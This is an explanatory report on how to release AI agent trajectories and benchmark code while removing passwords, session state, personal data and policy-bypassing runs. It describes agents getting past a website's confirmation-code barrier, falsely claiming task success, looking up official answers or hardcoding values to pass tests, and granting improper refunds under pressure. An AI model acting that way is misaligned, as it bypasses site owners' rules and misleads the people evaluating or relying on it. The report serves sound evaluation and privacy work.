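# Releasing AI agent trajectories and benchmark code: controls on credentials, private state and policy bypass

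## What an agent run records and what a release contains

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a browser or desktop by reading the screen or page and issuing clicks, keystrokes and commands. Researchers test these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent completed each one. Software called a harness starts the environment, runs the agent, records what happens and grades the result. A trajectory, also called a trace, log or transcript, is the step-by-step record of one run.

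Many groups publish their trajectories and benchmark code so that outsiders can check the scores. These files can contain a working password, an active login session, someone's home address, or a demonstration of an agent bypassing a website's rules. Preparing a release means removing or withholding this material while leaving enough for outsiders to check the scores.

### One task in five steps

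Suppose a research group wants to know whether an agent can change the delivery address on a web shop order. The group has a customer account in the name of Anna Berg. In the instruction, the group gives the agent her username and password and tells it to change the address on her desk lamp order to 12 Mill Lane.

*cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents work, defines a computer-use task (*E*, *s*⁰, *p*, *V*) as an interactive environment, its initial state, an instruction in ordinary language and a verification function. Here the environment is the shop, and the initial state is Anna Berg's account with the old address on the order. The verification function looks up the order after the run and checks the address.

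In step 1, the agent logs in. It receives a screenshot of the login page and types the password. The page shows the password as dots, so the screenshot doesn't reveal it, but the action record contains the typed text. If the harness also captures network traffic, the password can appear again in the login request. The shop replies with a session cookie, a small file that keeps the user logged in. Cookies and similar browser storage make up the session state, and anyone with a copy may be able to act as Anna Berg without her password.

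In step 2, the agent looks for the order on the account page, which lists her name, phone number, saved addresses and past purchases. The screenshot captures what fits on the screen, while the page structure (the text and elements behind the picture) often also includes what has scrolled out of sight.

**Step 3: meeting a barrier.** The agent opens the address form, and a notice says that the customer must confirm any change with a code sent to her phone. The agent has no phone, so it should stop and report the problem. *WebRider* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on public websites, has a similar rule: when a site denies access, the agent must stop the automation, signal a failure and leave the access policy alone.

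In step 4 of this run, the agent finds a way to save the new address without the code, and the harness records how. This makes the run a policy-bypassing trajectory, meaning one in which the agent gets past a rule or barrier set by a website, an operator or the benchmark.

**Step 5: answering and grading.** The agent writes that Anna Berg's lamp will now go to 12 Mill Lane. The harness reads the shop's database, finds the new address and records a pass. The grade does not show what happened in step 4.

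### The layers of the record

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are hard to identify because the benchmark, the model's provider and the scaffold (the tools, prompts and feedback loops around the model) each contribute some of the instructions. Anna Berg's password could therefore be in the task text, a settings file or both.

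Most of the record covers execution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, tested agents on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live websites and kept five layers for each run: a video of the session, a screenshot for each action, the web traffic, the agent's messages and the low-level browser actions. The median Claude Sonnet 4.6 run had 61 tool calls but 710 network requests. Zhang and colleagues also sorted 177,687 requests of types that can send or change data, excluding final submissions. More than half went to third-party tracking and advertising services, and 0.7%, or roughly 1,200, concerned logins. A reviewer who checks only the screenshots will miss all of these requests.

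Researchers still have good reason to keep the browser traffic. In *Environment Maps* (2026), the harness saved a network archive, a standard file of everything the browser sent and received, so that a separate program could grade the runs offline.

Tool output is the text an agent gets back when it runs a command or calls a service. Some of the agents in *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark built around a simulated personal computer, could type shell commands as well as click. If such an agent prints a settings file, any key in that file enters the trajectory.

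Model reasoning is the working text that a model produces before it acts. According to *AgentTell* (2026), a study of how browser agents leak information, the Browser Use library saves the model's output, the page address and the result of each action at each step. The output includes a memory field, a note that the agent writes and later rereads. A password or phone number copied into that note in step 1 of the lamp task could appear in every later step.

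Some reasoning is recorded in a form that the researcher cannot read. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, each reasoning block carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the user's software stores and sends back unchanged. The readable part is only a summary, and on many models it is empty by default. OpenAI's reference page *websocket events* also lists an option to return encrypted reasoning. These encrypted blocks end up in saved logs. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, recovered 182 credentials and 367 items of personal data from blocks in publicly shared logs. Blocks from four recent Anthropic models now work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. This limits what a stranger can do with a copy, but the person publishing the log still cannot see what the blocks contain.

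The final answer and the grade are separate layers because agents are often wrong about their own success. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) introduced faults and distractions into seven self-hosted websites and ran six browser agents on them. In 75% of the failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Their grader therefore ignores the agent's claim and checks the site's stored data against a list of changes the agent had to make and a list of data it had to leave alone. In the lamp example, the delivery address must change and every other order must stay the same.

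A check like that needs a copy of the data. The harness in *WebHarbor* (2026) stores the final answer, the browser state and timestamped screenshots, and separately keeps the site's access log and copies of the database from before and after the run. The database copies capture the site state, meaning the accounts, orders, messages and other records on the website at that time. Publishing them may do no harm if the site is a replica with made-up customers, but if it is a company's test server with real customer records copied in, the copies that show one changed address also contain every other customer's address.

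### What ships with the code

A benchmark release has five main parts: the tasks, the harness, its configuration, the environment images and the answer keys. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, each task has its own directory with a metadata file, a recipe for building the environment, the instructions, a reference solution and a test script. The solution and the tests together are the answer key.

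A benchmark's answer key can also be a recording. For each task in *ClawBench*, a person completed it on the live site with the same recording setup as the agent, and the judging model compared the two runs. Publishing that kind of answer key means publishing a person's browsing session, including whatever they typed into forms.

Configuration files record which versions and settings produced a result. The collection software in *Roller* (2026) links each batch of runs to fingerprints of the task files, the model and harness settings, and the exact environment images. Each saved sample contains the agent's session file, its outputs and any captured traffic between the harness and the model. Configuration files often also contain the API key billed for model use, so releasing a file that makes the experiment repeatable may let strangers use the model at the key owner's expense.

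An environment image is a saved copy of a computer, ready to start. The one in *MyPCBench* boots an Ubuntu desktop that logs in automatically and runs 17 web applications. Anyone who downloads an image gets its databases, its accounts and any files the builder forgot to delete.

Two releases differ widely in what they withhold. Li and colleagues published 4,096 task descriptions, step records with screenshots, evaluation results and code. They left out credentials, account state, tokens, browser profiles and environment files containing secrets, as well as screenshots that third-party terms restrict. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) reports much stricter limits on the data its team collected by exploring mobile apps. The team withheld all raw screenshots, complete trajectories and account-related app states because any of them might contain private or licence-sensitive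 material. The stricter release gives outsiders less to work with, but the difference in caution makes sense because an app screen from inside an account shows more about its owner than a public product page does.

A third approach is to release a task rebuilt from the session rather than the session itself. *RealClawBench* (2026) starts from logs of real people using a deployed developer agent and turns suitable sessions into standalone tasks, each with a new instruction, a cleaned workspace, an automatic verifier and metadata. It uses only sessions whose content was safe to release.

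### Four problems with four remedies

The lamp task contains four kinds of sensitive material, and each can also turn up in the benchmark code.

| Problem | Where it appears in the lamp run | Where it can appear in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Instruction, typing action and login request | Model key in a configuration file; administrator password in an image |
| Private state | Session cookie, account page and database copies | Saved browser profile; database inside an image |
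| Person's name | Screenshots, page text, reasoning and final answer | Human reference run; sample customer records |
| Policy bypass | Reasoning, actions and traffic of step 4 | Reference solution or helper script that gets past a check |

A credential is any value that grants access to an account or service, such as a password, an API key or an access token. It is usually a short, exact string that software can find and replace with a placeholder. Readers lose almost nothing, since they can still see that the agent logged in. The owner can also revoke the credential, which is the only step that helps once someone has copied it.

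Private state is session state and site state that the public should not have. Logging out may invalidate a stolen cookie, but a list of past orders cannot be taken back once it is released. Blacking out a single line is not enough to make a browser profile or a database safe to release, so the usual remedy is to withhold the whole file or substitute an invented one. Without the database copies, however, an outsider cannot repeat the grading of the lamp task from the original evidence.

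Names are harder still to handle, because a person's identity cannot be reissued like a password. Replacing "Anna Berg" with "Customer 1" throughout, which is called pseudonymisation, keeps the record readable, but her phone number, street and purchases may still identify her. Anonymisation is stricter, because people should no longer be reasonably identifiable from what remains. Achieving it requires judging which combinations of details, in pictures as well as text, could identify someone.

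In a policy bypass, the sensitive part is the sequence of actions, which a search for secrets will not detect. A publisher has to recognise the behaviour and then either exclude the run or withhold the steps that show the method. Readers need to know if a run is excluded, because this changes the set of runs behind the published score. Excluding the lamp run, for example, would remove a pass.

Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. Even if the publisher deletes the password and renames the customer, the cookie may still open the account, and step 4 still shows how to save an address without the code. Using an invented customer from the start would have removed the privacy problem but not the bypass.

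### Who publishes these records

Academic groups publish most of the benchmarks described above, often with company researchers as co-authors. Yin and colleagues work at Duke University and Amazon, and Li and colleagues at Google and the University of California, Los Angeles. Some datasets record people instead of agents. *CUA-Suite* (2026), for example, offers about 55 hours of screen video of experts doing 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop applications.

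Kirgis and colleagues note that the operators of the prominent leaderboards SWE-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release logs alongside scores. Testing organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute also publish findings from the logs they examine, sometimes quoting a model's reasoning.

Publishing agent runs has recently become much easier for individual developers. On 7 April 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced in *Agent Traces on the Hub* that users could upload raw sessions from three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Pi, directly from the folders where those programs save them. The site recognises the format and opens the files in a viewer that shows prompts, replies, tool calls and results. Developers of other agents can write their logs in Hugging Face's *Session Traces Format*, a text format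 with one message per line and optional fields for the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the time. Trace Commons, a non-profit with a page on the same site, collects sessions that developers donate.

The announcement told users "No preprocessing needed", which is true of the file format. But Hugging Face's documentation page, *Agent Traces*, warns that the files can include prompts, command output, local file paths, screenshots, private code, personal data and secrets. It tells users to review and redact the files before publishing them, or to keep the dataset private if they are unsure. It also says that the easiest way to upload is to ask the agent to do it. A developer who follows that advice but skips the warning can publish a session without reading it.

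## Deciding what others must be able to check

Before removing anything, a publisher has to decide which checks the release must support. A reader who wants to add up the passes in a results table needs far less material than one who wants to know how the agent achieved them. By going through the paper claim by claim, the publisher can identify material that no check depends on and keep it private. The publisher can also see when a planned deletion would leave a claim without evidence.

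### Matching claims to checks

Suppose the lamp task is one of 100 and the paper reports 62 passes. To recompute that figure, an outsider needs a table with one row per run, showing the task number, the grade, and whether the run finished, crashed or never started. The table contains no names, page text or screenshots.

The release should include crashed runs because they can change the score. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents and found that none reported failed or skipped runs next to the headline score. It also compared two systems, both built on GPT-4o, on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. One system submitted nothing for 50 of the 500 tasks, and the other submitted nothing for 4. The gap between their scores is 15.6 percentage points if missing answers count as failures, and 13.3 if only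 submitted answers count.

Some publishers make recomputing their published numbers almost automatic. Each release of *LogDx-CI* (2026), a benchmark of tools that shorten software logs, includes fingerprints of its prompts, graders and case files, and the commands for recomputing a published number from those materials.

Re-grading applies a grader to saved outputs without running the agent again. To do this, an outsider needs the grader and whatever it reads. For the lamp task, the grader reads the delivery address before and after the run and a list of any other records that changed. The group can extract these few lines from its database copies and keep the copies private, but the outsider must then trust that the extraction is accurate.

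This check can matter a lot because results can depend on the grader. Masters and colleagues took recorded tool calls from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and replaced a grader that reads the final database with graders that compare the calls themselves. Scores changed by up to 16.9 points, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped ranks.

If the grader is a model, it may grade identical inputs differently the second time. *Reward Engine* (2026) restored saved office work from earlier runs, checked its fingerprints and graded it on 6 October 2026 without rerunning any agent. The paper warns that grading later adds variation from the judging model and the environment. A release should therefore give the rubric version used for each score, as *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) recommends.

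A grader can also give consistent but wrong scores if the answer key is faulty. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), whose tasks come from telemetry logs, treats rebuilding the answers from the source data and re-scoring a stored run as separate checks. Rebuilding the answers for the web shop would require the underlying order records.

Replay feeds the recorded events or actions back into a frozen copy of the environment to check whether they produce the same result. Anyone replaying a run needs both the event record and the copy, so the shop's customers should be fictional.

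Others can rerun an agent without its trajectories if they have the tasks, the harness, an environment, and the model's name and settings. A rerun shows whether the agent can do the job again, but it costs money and the model may have changed. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. They found that some providers change a model's weights without notice while keeping the same API endpoint.

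| Claim | Check | Least revealing material | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent passed 62 of 100 tasks | Recompute the table | One row per run with its grade and status | Whether the grades are right |
| The grades follow the stated rule | Re-grade the stored runs | Grader, rubric version and the fields that the grader reads | How the agent reached the result |
| The recorded actions produce the reported result | Replay the runs | Event record and a frozen environment with invented data | Whether the agent would act this way again |
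| Agents of this kind pass about 62% of such tasks | Run the agent afresh | Tasks, harness, environment and model settings | What happened in the original runs |

An outsider could do all four checks on the lamp task without noticing step 4, because each check ends by comparing results. To check a claim about how the agent behaved, they need the trajectory, or at least the part with the instructions, the barrier and what the agent did next.

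### Why scores need logs behind them

Kirgis and colleagues argue that agent scores are not credible without logs. They say people take a score as a sign that the agent has a certain ability, then assume that the ability will carry over to real work and that the agent is safe to deploy. A bare pass or fail can mislead people on all three counts. A coding agent may have passed by copying its fix from the project's version history, and a capable agent may have failed because a tool was missing. A web agent may have finished its task but ignored a rule about asking the user first.

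Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections. One is that a properly built benchmark would not need log analysis. They accept this in theory but reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut, especially in long tasks. The designer of the lamp task, for example, could have the grader test for a missing confirmation code, but would first have to think of that test.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. This is their reply to the possible objection that only results count, so an agent that succeeds in an unexpected way has still succeeded. An agent that succeeds because of a gap in one test shop may fail in the next, and an agent that takes dangerous steps on the way should be judged differently from one that doesn't.

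A practical objection is harder to dismiss. Long logs need model judges, the judges make mistakes, and someone has to check them, which takes money that could have paid for more test runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding a named behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps, and that a judge reads each log only a few times. How far this holds depends on the judge and the behaviour. In their case study, they checked the judges' findings by hand.

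That study covers the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and follows a policy document. Kirgis and colleagues searched results from 13 models for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed relatively often, and used these tasks to write a rubric. Model judges then assessed whether the agent deserved a pass, based on the prompt, the full log, the agent's answer and the official answer, but not the grade.

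Of the 50 tasks, 25 had errors: nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. The study's main measure was the share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts. Averaged over the models, this share rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when the team excluded the faulty tasks. If every task counts equally, the average on the excluded tasks must have been about 1.6%.

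This is strong evidence that the published scores understated what the agents could do. It is weaker evidence of the true score, because the search was for runs that were wrongly failed. Tasks that agents passed by a shortcut would have been harder to find this way. Kirgis and colleagues later learned that another team had reported many of the same faults in 2025, which makes the faults more credible.

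In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but the logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

Kapoor and colleagues found similar problems across a wider range of tests. They used model judges to search 1,634 logs from three benchmarks on web research, scientific programming and the reproduction of published studies. In eight cases, an agent had found the official answer online instead of working it out. Some agents wrote plausible values directly into their programs to pass the tests. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file. They examined the airline test separately and found that agents had booked flights with the wrong credit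 card.

The airline logs also revealed a fault in the testing software, where one agent setup from τ-bench's official repository included actual benchmark tasks among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and then dropped the setup from their analysis. The leak invalidated a whole set of results, so it mattered more than the eight looked-up answers, which appeared in only a small share of the logs.

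Several researchers, including Kirgis and Kapoor, worked on both projects, so the two are not independent evidence. Masters and colleagues, a separate team, reanalysed public records from GAP, a benchmark that reports whether agents refuse harmful requests in their written replies. Of 4,855 replies that counted as safe, 1,002 came with forbidden tool calls. The records included labels for both the text and the tool calls, so the team could find this without running any agents.

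None of this requires a group to publish every log in full. The airline customers are simulated, which removes most of the privacy problem. For more sensitive logs, Kirgis and colleagues recommend redacting them and giving access only to independent evaluators. How many logs to release also depends on the claim. A single trajectory can prove that an agent once did something, but showing how often it happens requires all the runs or a random sample. Readers also need the agent's full instructions to tell a broken rule from an unexpected but permitted step.

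### Replay classes and an evidence gate

In *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents*, Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026) decided in advance what outsiders would be able to repeat. Their suite combines very short browser tasks (MiniWoB++), longer tasks on full websites (WebArena Verified) and a set of software repairs. Each of the three has its own replay class.

MiniWoB++ has class R0, which preserves summary statistics. An outsider can recheck the totals but may not be able to replay an individual run step by step. WebArena Verified has class R1, which replays the recorded events against a frozen version of the grader. Replay averaged about 6 milliseconds, compared with about 7 seconds for live execution. The software repairs have class R2, which freezes the code repository or a snapshot of the environment, along with the program that tests each repair.

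The classes describe what outsiders can repeat, not how hard the tasks are. Some would expose much more than others. For the web shop, R0 would reveal only totals. R1 would include the typed password and the account page unless the group removed them, and R2 would need a copy of the shop's database. Zhong and colleagues leave credentials, cookies and raw browser sessions out of their release.

They also built an evidence gate, a set of conditions that a run must meet before it can support a number in the paper. The run needs an identified task and environment, a named source for the agent's actions, a complete record, a final grade, and the versions of the software involved. Tests of the setup do not qualify. The gate admitted 930 of 2,114 recorded rows. Of the 1,184 it excluded, 271 were stress tests without the required labels, and 913 were not marked as evidence for the paper.

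The reason given for excluding the 913 rows is weak, because a missing mark doesn't tell readers why the team left it off. Zhong and colleagues do explain that the excluded rows include setup tests and diagnostic runs, and they release tables of the exclusions. Readers would have to go through those tables to be sure the team hadn't left out unwelcome results.

The admitted rows also need careful checking. Of the 930, 804 come from MiniWoB++ and only 81 from WebArena Verified, so the evidence comes mostly from very short tasks. Zhong and colleagues therefore make no claim about which model is best.

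A gate like this checks a run's records but not the agent's conduct. The lamp run would pass because it has a complete record and a final grade. If the publisher later excludes it for bypassing a rule, the same record-keeping could still document its removal.

### Two releases that keep the logs private

In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied web agents that give away personal information when an online form asks for something the user did not supply. They tested six models and three agent programs on four websites of their own, with invented users, and found an average unauthorised disclosure rate of about 37%. They published the websites, the prompts, the code for the metrics, and scripts for two of the agent programs. They withheld the full output logs, browser profiles, API keys, and the code for connecting to DoBrowser, a commercial agent. They argue that withholding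 these does not affect reproducibility because outsiders can recompute every reported metric from the published material.

That is true only in a loose sense. Their task success rate is

TS = (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*ₙ) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of runs, and *S* is 1 for a run that completes the task with valid entries and 0 for any other. The published code contains the rule for assigning a 1 or a 0, but the values for the original runs come from the withheld logs. An outsider has to run the agents again, obtain new values and calculate a new rate. This tests whether the finding holds up, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the original count.

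A rerun may also produce a different rate by chance. Cheong and colleagues ran each configuration ten times. If the true success rate is 50%, the standard error for ten runs is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 16 percentage points. For the difference between two sets of ten runs, it is about 22 points. An outsider who gets 30% where the paper reports 50% therefore has little reason to suspect an error. Averages over many configurations vary less, so a rerun is a better test of the overall disclosure rate than of the rate for any single configuration.

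Readers cannot reproduce even the overall rate with the published scripts alone, because it includes DoBrowser. DoBrowser had the highest disclosure on three of the four websites, where its rate for users' own data ranged from 66% to 79%. Cheong and colleagues separately acknowledge that they cannot offer exact reproducibility with closed models.

Some of their explanations also depend on the logs. When they gave the agents stricter privacy instructions on the travel site, two models fell to zero successes. They concluded from the traces that these models had filled required fields with placeholders such as "N/A". Readers cannot confirm this for the original runs.

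Since every user in the study is invented, privacy is a weak reason for withholding the logs, and the release statement gives no other reason. A table with the outcome of each run would have been enough for readers to recompute the metrics, and logs with any keys removed would have allowed an audit.

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDance*, had a much better reason for secrecy, since publishing their benchmarks would mean publishing parts of real users' sessions. They started from 252,557 sessions in which people had used two deployed agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, for real work. Their software finds a point where an agent misbehaved, cuts the session just before it and asks another model for the next turn. Each test item therefore contains the real session up to the cut. This produced 107 benchmarks with 4,125 items, on which nine models had an average pass rate of 26.7%. The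 sessions were de-identified, but Min and colleagues still decided against releasing them.

The team states that nobody can rebuild the exact benchmarks from public data, although others can apply the method to their own sessions. Outsiders therefore cannot test a new model on the same items. They have to rely on the team's quality check, in which two annotators both confirmed the misbehaviour in 84 of 100 sampled items. This result supports the method but does not replace outside inspection. A table of scores per item would let readers recompute the averages without seeing a session, and gated access could let some of them inspect the sessions themselves.

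Cheong and colleagues' release is more useful to anyone who wants to repeat an experiment, but Min and colleagues describe more accurately what outsiders can check.

### What conferences require

Conference rules set a minimum for many releases. For 2026, the evaluations and datasets track at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required authors to submit code if their main contribution was something for others to run, such as a benchmark suite or a test environment. It encouraged code with other papers. Reviewers had to be able to open the code and data without asking the authors, and papers that did not comply could be rejected without review. If a paper was accepted, its code and data had to be public by the deadline for the final version.

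New datasets also needed a machine-readable description in the Croissant format. The NeurIPS hosting guidelines exempted authors from the dataset hosting rules if their contribution was an executable environment.

In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2026) allows only narrow exceptions to public release. Authors may keep a hold-out set of test items private, so that models cannot train on them, as long as the public part of the dataset is the main contribution. NeurIPS accepts gated access only where the public good requires it, as with sensitive medical data. The access procedure must be open to a large section of the public, work quickly and stay in place for many years. Authors who restrict access for other reasons risk rejection. Authors may share a dataset through a private link during review, but they must publish it later.

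A benchmark like Min and colleagues' would be hard to fit into these exceptions because all its test items are private. A paper on such a benchmark would have to present the software as its main contribution.

NeurIPS requires every paper to include a checklist, in which it asks authors for some way to reproduce or verify the results, even when the model is closed. Authors should also name any experiments that their scripts do not cover. They may answer "no" to the question about open code and data unless the code is central to the paper. If the data or model carries a high risk of misuse, they should describe their safeguards, such as usage guidelines or restrictions on access.

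Under the NeurIPS handbook, authors should minimise personal information in datasets unless the people concerned have consented, and should give outsiders what they need for scrutiny. The two can conflict in an agent log. Neither the checklist nor the call for papers mentions agent trajectories, so a group could meet the rules by releasing tasks, code and scores while withholding every original run.

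The *Call for Artifact Evaluations* from MLSys, a conference on machine learning systems, invited authors of papers accepted for 2026 to submit their software and data to a committee. The committee assesses whether the material is available, whether it works and whether it reproduces the key results, and it keeps submissions confidential. A group with sensitive logs could in principle get an outside check this way without publishing them.

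## Finding and removing credentials

Readers of the lamp run lose very little if Anna Berg's real password is removed. Even a replay can use an invented password, if the frozen copy of the shop accepts it. Finding every copy of the real password is the difficult part.

A group that plans ahead will have fewer copies of its credentials to find. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues for keeping keys out of the model's text entirely, and evaluates a design that puts a vault between the agent and the services it calls. A group can also open accounts only for the benchmark and close them before publishing. Some releases contain keys that never worked. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) could not remove the API keys that came with simulated environments such as AppWorld, so it verified that they were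 fake and left them in.

These precautions cover only the credentials that someone planned for. A token that the shop issues during a run, or a developer's own key, can still end up in the log.

### Where credentials hide

A publisher can search a log for credentials in four ways. Exact matching finds values the publisher already knows. Pattern matching finds standard formats, such as the prefixes many companies put on their keys. An entropy search flags strings that look random, as most keys do. In a model review, a language model reads the log and flags anything that seems to be a secret.

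Suppose Anna Berg's password is birch&48. It and the other credentials in her run could turn up in at least eight places.

| Place | Example | Searches likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Log in as anna.berg with birch&48" | Pattern and entropy, because a short password has no standard form |
| Environment variable (a setting that programs read when they start) | The key that pays for the model | Exact matching, if nobody put this key on the list |
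| Command output | A list of running programs, with a key inside one start command | Patterns that expect a name, an equals sign and a value |
| Request header | A token that the shop issued after login | Exact matching, because the token did not exist before the run |
| Web address | The password written as birch%2648 | Exact matching of the original spelling |
| Screenshot | A key displayed on a settings page | Every text search |
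| Encoded text | YmlyY2gmNDg=, the same password in Base64 | Exact matching and most patterns |
| Model reasoning | "The password is a tree, an ampersand and 48" | Exact, pattern and entropy |

Command output deserves particular attention. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 17,022 skills (packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent extra abilities) from a public marketplace. They used automated searches to narrow these to 3,156 suspicious ones, which they ran in isolated containers with mock credentials. They then reviewed by hand the 1,427 that showed signs of a leak and confirmed 1,708 problems in 520 skills.

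In most of the affected skills (437), the developers were careless rather than malicious. Printed output, mainly from debugging, accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in these skills (73.5%). For example, a developer prints a token while testing and forgets to delete the line. The software that runs the agent then copies whatever the script prints into the model's context, and from there the token can enter the trajectory.

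These counts cover flaws in skills and don't measure how often published logs contain a secret. But they show that a group can clean its own prompts and settings and still publish a key that someone else's script printed. Chen and colleagues also found credentials in command arguments, web addresses, shell histories and temporary files. Their nine credential types make a reasonable checklist: API and cloud keys, OAuth tokens (which let one service act for a user on another), database logins, passwords, SSH and TLS private keys, encryption keys, session tokens, webhook secrets and cryptocurrency wallet keys. Cookies and saved browser logins need separate treatment.

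A pattern-based scanner can miss a key that appears in plain text. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a debugging command that listed a running experiment together with its full start command, which contained an Azure key as a fallback value inside a longer shell expression. A pattern written for simple assignments can easily miss a key in that position.

Base64 encoding turns each group of three bytes into four characters, so the same password looks different depending on what comes before it. One common login header encodes the username and password together, so a search for YmlyY2gmNDg=, which is Anna Berg's password encoded on its own, would not find it there. Decoding such strings and searching the result is safer than searching for an encoded copy.

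Agents also mistype passwords. If an agent enters birch&84 before the correct password, the log contains a string that is not on any list of known credentials but reveals nearly the whole password. Publishers should check everything typed into password fields, including failed attempts.

The best way to search for credentials depends on the part of the log. *opentraces*, an open-source tool for publishing coding sessions, checks ordinary messages with pattern matching, an entropy search and a classifier. It uses only pattern matching on tool results, where random-looking strings are normal, and on reasoning, where an entropy search produces too many false positives. It then scans the finished file again, in case the first scan mishandled a field containing a secret. According to its documentation, the tool can still miss secrets that are paraphrased in reasoning or written in unusual formats.

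Some tools redact text according to the file it came from, so they don't need to recognise the secret itself. *pi-share-redacted-gist* removes everything the agent read from or wrote to high-risk files, such as SSH keys and cloud credentials. This protects passwords that have no recognisable form, but it also removes harmless lines, so readers may not be able to tell which setting the agent changed.

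### The pi-share-hf pipeline

*pi-share-hf* combines several of these methods. It is an open-source program that publishes sessions from the Pi coding agent, one software project at a time. Hugging Face points Pi users to the program in its documentation.

The program first collects the project's sessions and replaces known secrets, which it takes from the user's shell settings file and any list the user supplies. The list is itself a security risk, so the instructions are to create it just before the run, keep it out of version control and delete it afterwards.

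It makes sense to do the exact matching before any general search. A match on a known value is almost never a false alarm, whereas general patterns also match harmless strings. Exact matching also catches passwords like birch&48, which have no recognizable pattern. Removing the known keys first keeps the scanner from reporting them in session after session, so anything it does report is something the publisher didn't know about.

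The next step applies deny patterns, which the user writes to describe names, topics or projects that must never appear in public. If a session matches any pattern, the whole session is rejected. For example, the lamp group might list the name of a company that lent it a test server. A session that mentions the company is rejected because removing only the name may leave plenty of other detail about the company's systems.

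TruffleHog, a secret scanner, then searches the redacted files for credentials. Secret scanners may also test whether the credentials they find still work. TruffleHog labels each finding verified, unverified or unknown, and a finding with any of these labels blocks the session.

Blocking a session on an unverified finding means that nobody has to judge individual hits to decide whether it can go out, which is the practical reason the documentation gives. A stronger reason is that an outside scanner may be unable to test a key for a company's internal server, so a failed test doesn't prove that the key is dead. A hit can also be a sign of other secrets nearby. For example, an agent might print a settings file that contains an access token and, on the next line, a database password. If the scanner recognised only the token, a program that replaced it and let the session through would publish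 the password.

This rule suits someone who is donating sessions and can do without a few, but it suits a benchmark less well, because the published score covers every run and the blocked runs may well be the ones in which agents dealt with logins and settings. A benchmark team could instead inspect the text around the hit, add every secret it finds to the list of known values, and repeat the checks, starting with exact matching. If the log still fails, the team can withhold it but keep the run's row in the results table.

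A language model then reviews the remaining sessions. For each one, it receives files describing the project and a plain-text transcript of the redacted session. It checks whether the session is about this project, whether it is fit to publish, and whether it still seems to contain sensitive data. This review can catch a password described in words or unrelated private work. It also sends the transcript to the company that runs the model, which is one more reason to run the cheaper local searches first.

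The model reviews only a plain-text transcript, so it doesn't check images. The program saves images from the uploadable sessions in a separate folder for the user to review, and rejecting an image rejects its session. Users can also strip all images. At this stage they can search the remaining text for words such as "finance" or a client's name and reject sessions by hand.

The upload step sends only sessions that have passed every check, and it skips any session without a recorded review. Its trial mode shows what it would upload. The scanner's reports stay on the user's machine.

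The order of the steps is sound, but the documentation gives no error rates, so users can't tell how many secrets to expect will remain in the output. The program handles only Pi's session files, so a group releasing browser runs would have to add its own searches for network archives, videos and database copies.

### What to put in place of a credential

Once a search finds a credential, the publisher can delete or replace it. The choice affects what others can do with the log.

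| Replacement | birch&48 becomes | Replay | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | The login fails | Readers may not be able to tell that the agent typed a password |
| Typed placeholder | [PASSWORD_1] | Works if the replay software substitutes a valid test password | Shows the type, and where the same password recurs |
| Hash | A long string of letters and digits | Works only with a similar substitution | Shows where the same value recurs, but may be open to guessing |
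| Format-preserving fake | maple#73 | Works unchanged if the test account has this password | Reads naturally, but readers may take it for a real password |

Xia and Park measured how the way private values are replaced affects an agent's ability to complete tasks. Their system replaces the values before a transcript goes to the model's provider and restores them on the user's own computer when the agent needs them. They tested it with four models on 200 tasks. The models completed between 93.5% and 100% of the tasks with the original transcripts, but only 2.5% with generic redaction. They completed between 20.5% and 38.5% with typed placeholders, and between 89.5% and 100% with the full system, which keeps the format of the original values.

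I would be wrong to read these figures as a verdict on published logs, and publishers should resist doing so as well.

The system rewrote file paths and names as well as credentials, so passwords alone don't explain the gap between the methods. The agents were also still working, whereas someone reading a finished log only needs to follow what happened, and a placeholder like [PASSWORD_1] is usually enough for that. Fake values are worth the extra effort in files that software has to run or that others will use to train agents.

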